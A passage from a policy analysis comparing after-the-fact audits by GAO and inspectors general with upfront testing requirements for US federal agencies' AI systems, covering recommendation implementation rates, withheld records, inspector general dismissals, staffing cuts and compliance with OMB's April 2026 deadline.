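Agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations by July 2025, 19 months after GAO published them. At the government-wide pace, they would have implemented about 13.

| What GAO recommended | Number of recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the agency's AI use case inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring each AI application into line with Executive Order 13960 or retire it | 10 | 0 |
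| Review the agency's authority over AI and send OMB a plan for using it | 4 | 1 |
| Carry out government-wide tasks, such as issuing guidance | 6 | 3 |

The shortfall is large. If each of the 35 recommendations had an independent 37 percent chance of being finished by then, the chance of four or fewer being finished would be less than one in 1,000. But fifteen are for the same correction and ten are for the same kind of plan, so a single obstacle could hold up many of them. The shortfall is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for 35 unrelated recommendations.

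The audit may have contributed little even to the four recommendations that agencies implemented. The order that satisfied the roadmap recommendation predated GAO's report. Two more were for the Office of Personnel Management, which had already compiled a list of programs that rotate employees between jobs and was finishing a report on how to use them to spread AI expertise. The remaining one was for the Department of Transportation, which sent OMB its plan in April 2024. Agencies implemented none of the other 31 recommendations in the next 15 months.

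Open disagreement explains little of this. Ten of the 19 agencies accepted everything GAO recommended to them, and only OMB and the White House science office rejected a recommendation outright. For 15 of the recommendations, agencies gave GAO expected completion dates between September 2024 and January 2025, but GAO did not count any of them as implemented in July 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about newer promises, such as the completion dates the Department of Agriculture gave its inspectors.

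Other AI recommendations have had mixed results. The IRS had completed only two of 16 by December 2025. At the government-wide pace, it would have completed about four, even if GAO had made all 16 at the end of 2024. The Defense Department did better, completing six of the seven recommendations from GAO's 2022 review by August 2026, compared with about five at the government-wide pace. Agencies are not always slow to act on AI recommendations, at least when these mostly ask an agency to revise its own strategy.

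The count of four may be out of date. In November 2026, GAO wrote that agencies had acted during fiscal year 2026 on recommendations to improve their AI oversight, but it did not say how many or which ones. To match the government-wide pace by December 2026, agencies would need to have implemented about 20 of the 35.

### Changed rules and slow records

Some of the delay came from changes in the rules. Under the 15 inventory recommendations, agencies were to follow the official instructions, which OMB rewrote for 2024. The Department of Transportation sent GAO an inventory in May 2024 but had used the previous year's instructions, so it would have to update the inventory. The State and Treasury departments told GAO that they would make their inventories comply with the new guidance once OMB had finished it. The rules then changed again in early 2025.

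This reasonably excuses part of the delay, since an agency has little reason to perfect a document that will soon be obsolete. It is less convincing for the ten missing plans, because the order requiring them stayed in force.

Agencies may also have carried out some of the 31 recommendations that GAO still lists as open. The Environmental Protection Agency said that by the end of 2023 it had put in place a plan to comply with the order, but it gave GAO no documents to prove it. The departments of Labor and Health and Human Services had not updated GAO on their progress by July 2024.

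Delays in recording completed recommendations probably can't explain the whole gap. They affect the government-wide rate too, although they matter more for recommendations that are only 19 months old. Even if GAO learned of every completed recommendation six months late, its records should still show about ten of the 35 as implemented. The actual total would rise only to six if it included the two that agencies had largely completed, the Office of Personnel Management's job category and OMB's guidance.

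### Why recommendations stay open

*Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (Paul, 2026) describes the conditions under which agencies do and do not act on recommendations. Kshemendra Paul is a retired federal official who has seen this process from both sides, at OMB and later as an assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy. The Program Integrity Alliance, a nonprofit that works on preventing fraud and waste in public spending, published the research paper.

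Paul says progress on recommendations depends mainly on leadership. Recommendations advance when an agency's leaders make them a priority, and they stall when those leaders leave or treat oversight as an obstacle. The Defense Department's experience fits this account, since reorganizing its AI office delayed its guidance on roles.

Agencies also lack the resources to do everything auditors ask, so they favor recommendations that match their existing priorities. GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025, and its *Potential Financial Benefits* (2026) counts 5,767 that were open that October, including those addressed to Congress. With so many to address, an agency whose leaders want to adopt AI quickly may reasonably give an inventory correction low priority.

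GAO tries to influence which recommendations agencies act on first by naming some as priorities and writing to agency heads about them. It sent 31 such letters in fiscal year 2025 and wrote to some agencies' chief information officers for the first time. But as of July 2026, NASA had four open priority recommendations and had implemented none since GAO's previous letter 11 months earlier. That could easily be chance, because an agency with four recommendations, working at the government-wide pace, would finish none of them in 11 months about a third of the time.

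Pressure from Congress gives agencies a strong incentive to act, but Paul finds that Congress has become less engaged in oversight. GAO's senior officials also testified less often, 46 times in fiscal year 2025 compared with 67 in fiscal year 2021. The 2025 figure was about half the target of 90, a shortfall GAO attributes partly to committees holding fewer hearings.

GAO has asked Congress to step in at the Defense Department, but that may not bring quick results because Congress can also be slow. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Congress fully addressed only 11 of GAO's recommendations to it, including one from January 2008. Another 277 were still open, 154 of them more than five years old.

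Some recommendations take years because the problem is hard, and auditors generally give credit only when the work is complete. Recommendations are also difficult to close when they are vague or cover several deficiencies at once. GAO's first AI recommendation to OMB had five parts, and a missing template was enough to keep it open. Splitting it into five recommendations might have shown more accurately what OMB had done, but it would not have produced the template any sooner.

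Paul also concludes that agencies disagree with auditors more often than their formal replies suggest. Some formally accept a recommendation but have no plan to carry it out. This could explain some of the missed deadlines on AI, though an agency that meant to comply but ran into new rules would also miss its deadline. GAO could distinguish the two cases by asking for early evidence of work, such as a draft or a named official in charge.

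Finally, findings often arrive too late for an agency to use. Paul recommends shorter, faster reports, including interim ones, and suggests auditors brief agencies early on their draft findings. The VA inspectors' early warning about chat tools is a good example.

### Faster-changing systems

A delay of 28 months matters more for AI than for most of what GAO audits, because a vendor may replace the model behind a chat tool several times in that period.

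The AI inventories give a rough idea of how quickly the systems change. Researchers who compared the 2024 and 2025 lists could match only 62 percent of the 2024 entries to a 2025 entry. If that happened every year, about a third of the uses listed at the time of an audit would still be traceable 28 months later. The true turnover is probably lower, because agencies rename systems and rewrite their descriptions. Some systems also last a long time. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used its Hurricane Score for about seven years, so even a slow correction could have helped many people.

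How much the delay matters depends on what the auditors recommend. If they tell an agency to repair a particular model, the agency may replace the model before repairing it. The people the old model harmed gain nothing, and the new one may have different faults that nobody has audited. A recommendation to improve a process, such as keeping an accurate inventory, stays useful when the models change. GAO's 35 recommendations all concerned processes. But until agencies act on them, they keep introducing AI under the old process, so a two-year delay in requiring tests, for example, means two years of untested launches.

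### What the eventual rate shows

Defenders of audits can point out that 77 percent is a high rate for nonbinding advice. The rate also excludes some successes. In May 2016, GAO recommended that the Department of Education set minimum hours for the call centers that serve student loan borrowers, because people in the Pacific time zone had trouble getting through. The department did so in October 2024, more than three years too late to count toward a five-year rate. Agencies also fix some problems before GAO publishes anything, as the IRS did when it corrected deployment dates in its AI inventory.

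GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, about $68 for every dollar spent on GAO, and reports another $62.5 billion for 2026. To claim a benefit, its staff must document how GAO's work led to it, and most of the estimates come from outside GAO.

The largest new benefit in 2025 came from changes to a program already running. In 2021 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had too few safeguards against fraud in its pandemic disaster loans, and recommended a plan for overseeing them. The agency added controls, including automated screening and checks against tax records. In July 2025 GAO found that these controls had saved $16.6 billion by stopping ineligible or fraudulent loans. Audits can improve a system after launch, and the agency made these changes without being forced to.

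This is good evidence for keeping audits, but it doesn't show that they can replace testing before launch. The loan program had a strong financial reason to improve, and the savings were easy to count. An agency whose model wrongly rejects applicants may save money by not fixing it. GAO estimates that implementing all its open recommendations would bring the government between $132 billion and $251 billion, but that range excludes benefits GAO cannot credibly put in dollars, such as public safety. It would probably also exclude most of the benefit of preventing wrongful AI decisions.

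The eventual rate also counts a correction in the first month the same as one in the sixtieth. The eight-year wait left West Coast borrowers with inconvenient call center hours, but someone whose benefits stop because of a faulty model may lose their home before a correction arrives 28 months after the audit.

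## Do auditors have the access, staff and independence they need?

If the government relied on audits alone, an AI failure that auditors could not investigate would probably continue until its victims exposed it. To investigate a failure, auditors need agency records, enough skilled staff to examine them, and leaders who can publish unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. Since January 2025, agencies have withheld records from GAO, the president has dismissed inspectors general, and audit offices have shrunk.

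### The right to see records

GAO has a broad right to agency records, but enforcing it takes time. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General can respond to a refusal in stages:

1. The Comptroller General sends the agency's head a written request that gives the legal authority and the reason for the inspection.
2. The agency's head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why.
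3. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, OMB, the attorney general, the agency's head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish anyone who disobeys its order.

GAO can sue about 40 days after its written request, though a ruling could take much longer. It can't sue for records about foreign intelligence activities that the president designates, or for records that another statute specifically protects. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations. OMB also writes the AI rules, so its director might be able to block a suit over records about how those rules are working.

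GAO lost an important test of this power in 2002, when it sued Vice President Cheney for records of an energy planning group. A judge dismissed the suit and GAO decided not to appeal, according to *The US General Accounting Office*. In 2017 Congress gave GAO explicit authority to sue for records and told the courts to recognize it. That should make a similar dismissal less likely, but it does not make the process faster.

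Inspectors general have a right to all of their agency's records unless a statute expressly limits their access, but under the U.S. Code they cannot subpoena a federal agency. If officials unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency's head. That is little help if the head ordered the refusal, but the inspector general can then warn Congress.

Inspectors general have more power over contractors than GAO does, because they can subpoena electronic data and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. GAO can subpoena a contractor only for records that GAO already has a right to see, by law or because the contractor agreed.

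### The DOGE data review

A recent GAO audit shows how much agencies can hinder an auditor by refusing to cooperate, although the audit did not concern AI. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, to modernize federal technology. The order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams, and members of Congress worried that these teams could expose or alter sensitive data.

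GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports on the teams at six agencies. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to establish which systems each team could use and whether the agencies and teams had followed IT security rules. The agencies gave it the following information:

| Agency | Access to systems | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Partial information | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training, with no evidence for the rest |
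| Department of Education | Partial information | Five of six team members signed the IT rules, with no document for the sixth |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial information | One background check was under way and another dated from 2017, with no confirmation that the person passed |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | None |
| Small Business Administration (SBA) | None | None |
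| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | None | None |

The first four agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and handled contracts, grants, staffing and finances. GAO could not determine whether particular team members could view personal information or change data, or whether the six agencies had the necessary safeguards. It did not find that the teams had misused the data, but it could not rule that out.

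The agencies gave several reasons for withholding information. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. Ranking members of several committees and five other Democratic lawmakers had requested the review, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). CFPB, Education and the SEC cited ongoing lawsuits or the nature of the information. CFPB also complained of "an undue burden on its operations". GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained and protected similar information in other cybersecurity audits.

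NOAA's argument has some basis, because the statute requires GAO to evaluate a program when a committee with jurisdiction asks, and it doesn't mention ranking members. But the same provision lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation without any request, so GAO has the better case. The objection about sensitive information is also weak, since the law requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency must. For records connected with a lawsuit, the president or OMB director may be able to certify that disclosure would do serious harm, but the agency itself can't.

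An incomplete set of records can leave auditors with almost no conclusion. Suppose they ask for 1,000 decisions made with an AI system, and the agency supplies 700, of which 14 are wrong. The error rate in that group is 2 percent. If all the missing decisions were correct, the overall rate would be:

14 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4 percent

If they were all wrong, it would be:

(14 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 31.4 percent

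The auditors can't assume that the missing decisions resemble the others, because the agency might have withheld the worst ones.

GAO learned much more when it had the records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO examined the sign-in logs for DOGE team members' accounts and found no evidence that they had entered any of the systems in question between April 16 and July 25, 2025. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO found that incomplete safeguards had allowed a team member to handle sensitive information insecurely. It made six recommendations in April 2026, and the bureau had implemented none of them by September.

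The refusals extended beyond these six agencies. The Executive Office of the President gave GAO no training records or financial disclosures for an August 2026 review of DOGE staff's ethics training, and ten agencies either did not supply information or answered late. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald, quotes a health department lawyer who told GAO that the department's "position has not changed" and asked to close the review. CBPP, a think tank critical of the administration, says the administration directed agencies not to cooperate with GAO.

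If there was such an instruction, agencies did not follow it consistently, since the IRS and the Defense Department supplied information for GAO's recent AI audits. Agencies may resist more when an audit concerns one of the president's most prominent projects, which an AI system could become.

### Dismissals of inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent more than a dozen inspectors general a two-sentence email removing them because of "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Lawfare counts 19 dismissals in total, including 17 that night.

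A 2022 amendment to the Inspector General Act requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime). Congress added it after President Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term, citing only a loss of confidence in them. Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in 2025 sued because the president had given neither the notice nor the reasons.

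The Justice Department replied that the law lets the president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the department argued the notice requirement is in a separate sentence from the removal power and does not limit it.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight. She reasoned, according to CBS News, that President Trump could give Congress notice and remove them again after 30 days. The court has not issued a final decision in the case or determined whether the eight are entitled to another remedy, such as back pay. In July 2026, the judge told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions.

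The ruling suggests the notice requirement can delay a dismissal but not prevent one. An inspector general who is about to criticize a project the president favors has little legal protection, and a successor might take the dismissals as a warning. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that 11 current and former staff members accused some of the new inspectors general of promoting the president and his appointees in ways that violate their offices' independence.

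The AI audits are evidence that the offices can still do critical work. The departments of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs both lost their inspectors general in the dismissals, yet their offices published the critical AI reviews of 2026. The health department's office also lost its inspector general and has since announced its own AI audit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't easily tell which audits an office's leaders decided not to start or which findings they softened.

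### The inspectors general's council and GAO's leadership

The inspectors general share a council that runs a training institute, writes quality standards and recommends candidates for vacant posts (CREW, *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General*, 2026). These services could be especially useful for AI, because a small office may not be able to afford its own specialists. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration put a hold on the council's funding in 2025.

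The council also investigates complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff, and it has done this poorly. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that the committee responsible met all its deadlines for opening and reviewing a case only 24 percent of the time. The five completed investigations GAO examined each took between 427 and 1,246 days, although the legal limit is 150. The committee's final reports also did not always explain why its conclusions differed from those of the office that investigated.

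GAO's review covered October 2020 to March 2025, so most of the problems it found predate the recent dismissals. These problems also strengthen the administration's case that the old system needed reform. Leading House Republicans criticized the council over GAO's findings in a July 2026 letter (House Oversight Committee, *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, 2026). Government Executive's *Inspectors General* reports that a House Republican bill would abolish the council and that the bill's supporters cited the same review. CREW, an advocacy group, opposes the bill.

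GAO recommended eight improvements, such as better tracking of investigations, and the council agreed to all of them. Abolishing the council would not by itself speed up investigations of complaints. But if audits are to be the main safeguard, someone has to investigate complaints promptly. Otherwise, an inspector general who overlooks a dangerous system could stay in office for years.

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has more legal protection than an inspector general. The term is 15 years, and the president cannot end it alone. But GAO had only an acting head, Orice Williams Brown, when it published its latest strategic plan in October 2026. The president nominates the permanent head, subject to Senate confirmation, and that person will decide whether to sue agencies that refuse to provide records.

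### Staff and money

GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and has funding for 3,353 in 2026. Its budget request for 2027 would pay for 3,210, almost 10 percent fewer than in 2025. GAO expected 36 percent of its senior executives and 20 percent of its supervisory analysts to be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal year 2026. It plans to replace only people in the most essential positions, though it will keep its intern program.

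GAO uses 96 percent of its engagement resources for work that Congress requests or requires, which leaves few people for subjects it chooses itself. Even if every employee worked on audits in 2027, the other 4 percent would be only about 128 people.

A rough calculation shows how little AI testing that would allow. The 2025 inventory lists about 227 deployed high-impact uses. If three people needed six months to test each one, testing them all would take:

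227 × 3 × 0.5 ≈ 340 staff-years

That is nearly the same as the reduction in GAO's staff, and more than two and a half years of work for the 128 people. Simple systems might need much less time and complicated ones much more. GAO could test only a sample of systems, but agencies would then know that auditors would probably not test any given one.

GAO intends to do more on AI. Its plan for 2027 to 2032, summarized in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026), includes assessing how agencies use and oversee AI. GAO also wants to streamline hiring for AI, data science and cybersecurity, and to train its existing staff. GAO is right to seek more expertise, but it will have to carry out the plan with a smaller workforce unless Congress provides more money. Its IT unit has lost many employees.

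Inspectors general have lost a larger share of their staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* estimates that inspector general offices in Cabinet departments are on average more than 19 percent smaller than in December 2024, and three have shrunk by at least 25 percent. The nonprofit also found that these offices issued 15 percent fewer audits on average in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. A government shutdown interrupted some inspectors' work in fall 2025, so the staff losses may not explain the whole decline.

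Congress has limited the damage by keeping average funding for inspectors general from falling since fiscal year 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. But the administration has proposed further cuts. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned that a 13 percent cut would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. Government Executive (2026) reports that administration officials expected staffing at Cabinet departments' inspector general offices to fall by another 9 percent on average, after a 10 percent drop in 2025.

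At least one acting inspector general is optimistic, calling this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud. That focus may bring good results, but a smaller office that concentrates on fraud may have less time to look for other problems, such as a model that wrongly denies benefits.

Auditors could make up some of the lost capacity by using AI. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that VA's inspectors also use Copilot Chat when they audit health care facilities. Such a tool could help a small team find contradictions in thousands of pages. Auditors would still have to check its work, since it might omit an important sentence. AI also can't analyze records that an agency refuses to provide.

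### What testing an AI system requires

A document review can succeed with policies and interviews, but an auditor who wants to know how often an AI system is wrong needs technical evidence:

- Logs of what went into the system, what came out, when, and what the employee did with the result. Without them, auditors can't choose a fair sample of real decisions.
- The version of the model and its settings at the time of each decision. If a vendor replaced the model in March, a test in June would not explain a wrongful rejection in January.
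- Test cases with reliable correct answers. For a benefits model, experienced caseworkers might have to decide several hundred claims again without seeing the model's answers.
- A way to run the system many times without affecting real people, such as a separate test account.

An agency that planned ahead can supply all of this for a system it built. But auditors with a right to records can get only the records that exist. No legal power could have helped VA's inspectors pick out the department's AI-written notes, because the notes weren't labeled.

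When an agency buys an AI system, the vendor may hold the logs and control the model. The contract can require the vendor to keep logs, announce updates and cooperate with testing. GAO can subpoena the vendor's records if the vendor has agreed in the contract to give it access. Without an audit clause, GAO might have to rely on other laws or the vendor's goodwill. An inspector general could still subpoena the vendor, but that would not help if the vendor had already deleted the logs.

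The limited evidence on what federal AI contracts provide is discouraging. The Air Force has complained about suppliers' secrecy. The IRS did not know about a contractor's AI, so it almost certainly had not negotiated the right to test it. GAO found four agencies unprepared to share lessons from buying AI, so they can't help others write better contracts.

If the agency has an account, auditors can test the system without the vendor's help by submitting test cases and comparing its answers with the correct ones. M-25-21 suggests a similar approach for agencies that can't see a vendor's code. This measures how the current version performs on those cases. Auditors can't use it to find out how an earlier version treated a particular person, and it may not explain why the system makes mistakes.

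### Which weaknesses would affect upfront requirements too?

Many of these problems would also make testing before launch harder. Testing takes skilled staff, and agencies have lost AI specialists too. Vendor secrecy is an obstacle at either stage, but an agency has more bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can make access for testing a condition of the purchase. An auditor who arrives later has to work with whatever access the agency negotiated.

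Upfront requirements do not ensure independence either. The agency employee who reviews an impact assessment may have less protection than an inspector general, and a president who wants to deploy a system quickly can change the rules as well as dismiss an inspector general. GAO is harder for a president to control because it works for Congress, and that is a good reason to keep outside audits even if the upfront rules are strict.

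Audits and upfront requirements differ most when information is missing. In the DOGE review, agencies withheld records, so GAO could not reach a conclusion and the DOGE teams did not have to stop work. Under a rule that requires evidence of testing before launch, missing evidence is a reason not to launch. The burden is on the agency to show that the system is safe enough, rather than on an auditor to show that something is wrong. This helps only if someone enforces the rule, and M-25-21 leaves enforcement largely to the agency that wants to use the system.

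## Do upfront requirements work any better?

Agencies can ignore upfront requirements as well as audit recommendations, so a fair comparison has to look at how agencies follow those requirements in practice. The best recent evidence comes from the deadline in M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put OMB's minimum practices in place for every high-impact use of AI or end that use.

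### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive. About 227 of the 445 were already deployed. Many of these were far from ready when agencies filed their entries. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training in only 18 percent of the entries that required an answer. The Justice Department described all of its training as in progress, and VA left the question blank every time.

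After the deadline, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed its answers on safeguards for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards |
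| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot, and gave no information about appeals for its other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use, and relabeled another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | Relabeled its two deployed uses as not high-impact |
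| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update |

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened to those systems between April and July.

These answers aren't enough to calculate a compliance rate. VA's 90 uses are about 40 percent of the 227 deployed uses, but some other agencies had reported safeguards before the deadline. Justice and Homeland Security, which have the most high-impact uses after VA, had published nothing new. An agency could also have completed an answer without doing the work.

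Still, the deadline had some effect. VA had earlier left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed uses, which equals the 90 it completed plus the four it withdrew. It dealt with all of them within weeks of the deadline, whereas civilian agencies took 19 months to implement four of GAO's 35 AI recommendations. VA may have put the safeguards in place long before it reported them, or it may have written the answers to meet the deadline. An inspector general could find out which by checking the dates on the test results.

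Agencies rarely used formal waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report any waivers, but FedScoop identified only one in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons learned. The department had labeled that tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver.

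An agency can avoid the minimum practices more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact than by obtaining a waiver. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said many agencies had relied on the argument that a system was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

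High-impact uses fell from roughly 16 percent of the inventory in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025. Part of the drop came from NASA, which listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began including research projects. Without NASA's entries, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

### Earlier mandates fared no better

Agencies had neglected binding AI rules before. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined the AI in Government Act, the 2019 executive order on AI leadership, and Executive Order 13960. They broke the three texts into 45 requirements, such as an instruction to publish a document, and searched for public evidence of each one in October and November 2022. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent.

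The results were worse for some individual duties. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. The researchers also looked for AI use case inventories at up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had published none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

This record is no better than the one for audit recommendations. At the pace agencies usually implement GAO's recommendations, they would finish about 43 percent of them in 23 months, roughly the age of the act and Executive Order 13960 when the researchers searched. Agencies had had longer to carry out the third text, which was between three and four years old. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because GAO can ask an agency for unpublished evidence, while the researchers had only public documents and may have missed some completed work.

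Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. Agencies could not always tell whether a rule covered them or what counted as AI. An upfront rule that clearly lists the agencies and systems it covers should therefore work better, though agencies would still need enough staff to carry it out.

Later rules brought more compliance with the easier duties. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that by January 2025, 94 percent of large agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, as OMB's 2024 memorandum required, though 89 percent of those officers also held another job. Fifty-five agencies had released compliance plans.

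The 2024 memorandum's safeguards were much harder to meet. OMB gave agencies up to an extra year to comply for 206 AI uses. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that agencies had trouble arranging independent evaluations, dealing with emerging risks and completing impact assessments. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) treats the extensions as a 91 percent non-compliance rate.

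That figure is probably too high. It implies about 226 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, while OMB's later file for 2024 contains around 340. If the number of extensions stayed the same, they covered about 60 percent of the uses. An agency with an extension had OMB's permission to take longer, so it was not breaking the rule. Even so, the extensions show that most of these systems were running without all the required safeguards.

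OMB then replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 2026. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, so they had about two years to prepare. His organization, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), summed up the first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice."

### Are widely ignored rules worth keeping?

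Critics of upfront rules can reasonably object that a test requirement protects nobody if agencies don't run the tests. The earlier worked example, in which a faulty benefits system affects 17,600 people over 44 months, assumed that the agency always ran a required test. Suppose instead that it does so with probability r, and that the test has a 70 percent chance of catching the fault. The expected number of people affected is:

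17,600 × (1 − 0.7 × r)

If agencies always comply, 5,280 people are still harmed, compared with 12,672 if they comply 40 percent of the time. The lower compliance rate eliminates most of the rule's benefit, though the rule still spares almost 5,000 people.

Non-compliance also reduces the cost, because an agency that skips the test doesn't delay its launch. In the notation of the earlier formula, the requirement is worthwhile when:

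r × f × c × n × T > r × d × b

The r on each side cancels out, so if testing is worth the delay when every agency complies, it is still worth it when only some do. Poor compliance is then a reason to enforce the rule rather than abolish it. This assumes that complying agencies have typical systems. If only the most careful agencies run the tests, their systems may have few faults to find, and the rule will impose delays where testing does the least good.

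A test done only for show is a bigger problem for the rule, because it causes the same delay but catches very little. In the earlier example, a test with a 70 percent chance of catching a fault was worth a three-month delay if more than about 7 percent of systems were faulty. If the test has only a 10 percent chance of catching a fault, more than half of all systems would have to be faulty to justify the same delay.

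### What upfront checks cost

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has complained that acquisition and security processes often take so long that agencies end up with outdated technology. FedScoop's report of his complaint includes no figures for the delay. He was complaining more about purchasing rules and authorizations to operate (ATOs) than about the AI tests in M-25-21, but an agency may have to complete all three before using a new tool.

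Delays do harm when a tool would help people, but safety rules don't cause all of them. Das and colleagues found that about one in five entries in the 2024 inventory on AI in development or later stages reported no central process for requesting the necessary computing resources. Some agencies also avoid the delay by skipping the check, as the Department of Agriculture did when it launched most of its AI without ATOs.

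According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the layers of AI and procurement rules are also hard to navigate and don't make clear when an agency should assess a product. An agency has the most bargaining power before it buys, but it may not yet know how its staff will use the product. If it waits until just before launch, it may already have spent too much to turn back.

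Some written assessments contain almost no information. For many Justice Department systems, every answer about safeguards was that "the case owner relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks." Das and colleagues also quote Homeland Security's entry for a tool that screened job applicants' resumes. The department wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during an impact assessment, although the tool was already in use.

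General-purpose tools are harder to test because even a sincere test can't cover everything employees will do with them. According to Ueland, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. A test of how well a chatbot summarizes policy documents would reveal little about how safely it drafts medical notes, a task VA clinicians were using chatbots for.

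The two uses that the Department of Energy relabeled at the deadline were Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio, both general-purpose products, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Neither label fits these products well, because some employees may use them to draft emails and others to help make decisions about people. The agency could instead approve particular tasks, test the high-impact ones before allowing them, and keep records of how employees use the products. Auditors could then check those records for uses that nobody had predicted, which tests before launch cannot find.

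### Has an upfront check stopped a government AI system?

The Department of Labor has made the most direct claim that an upfront requirement worked. It told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every AI use that did not meet federal standards. NASA made a similar statement. But neither agency named a system or released results from a failed test, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules stopped a dangerous tool or one that nobody wanted.

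Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the resume-screening tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July. The timing is consistent with an impact assessment having found a problem, but ICE gave no reason, and it was also under scrutiny for how it vetted recruits during a rapid expansion. Either way, the rule is supposed to make an agency complete the assessment before it uses a tool to judge real applicants.

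One review led Homeland Security to move Answer Engine, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, into the stricter high-impact category and describe its safeguards, FedScoop reported in July. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said this showed that reclassification "can work." But he criticized the department for marking the appeal process as not applicable even though the tool could contribute to a decision to stop someone from traveling.

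Evidence from outside federal AI is also mixed. HealthCare.gov opened on schedule despite a poor result in a capacity test, but advance checks on data profiles helped the Dutch police find many risks in time.

None of this is strong evidence that tests before launch have kept faulty federal AI out of use. Such successes would be hard to see, however, because when an agency abandons a system in testing, nobody is harmed and journalists have no reason to investigate. About 9 percent of the uses in the 2025 inventory were retired, but the questionnaire has no field for the reason. If OMB added one, researchers could count how many systems were retired because of a failed test, a lack of money or a better product.

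### Combining audits with upfront rules

The economic theory of accidents supports combining upfront requirements with after-the-fact controls when the after-the-fact controls are strong enough to make people more careful. Audits alone do little to make people more careful, but several arrangements could strengthen them.

M-25-21 orders agencies to stop using noncompliant high-impact AI, which gives auditors' findings more force. If auditors report that a system has no impact assessment, the agency is already required to write one or stop using the system.

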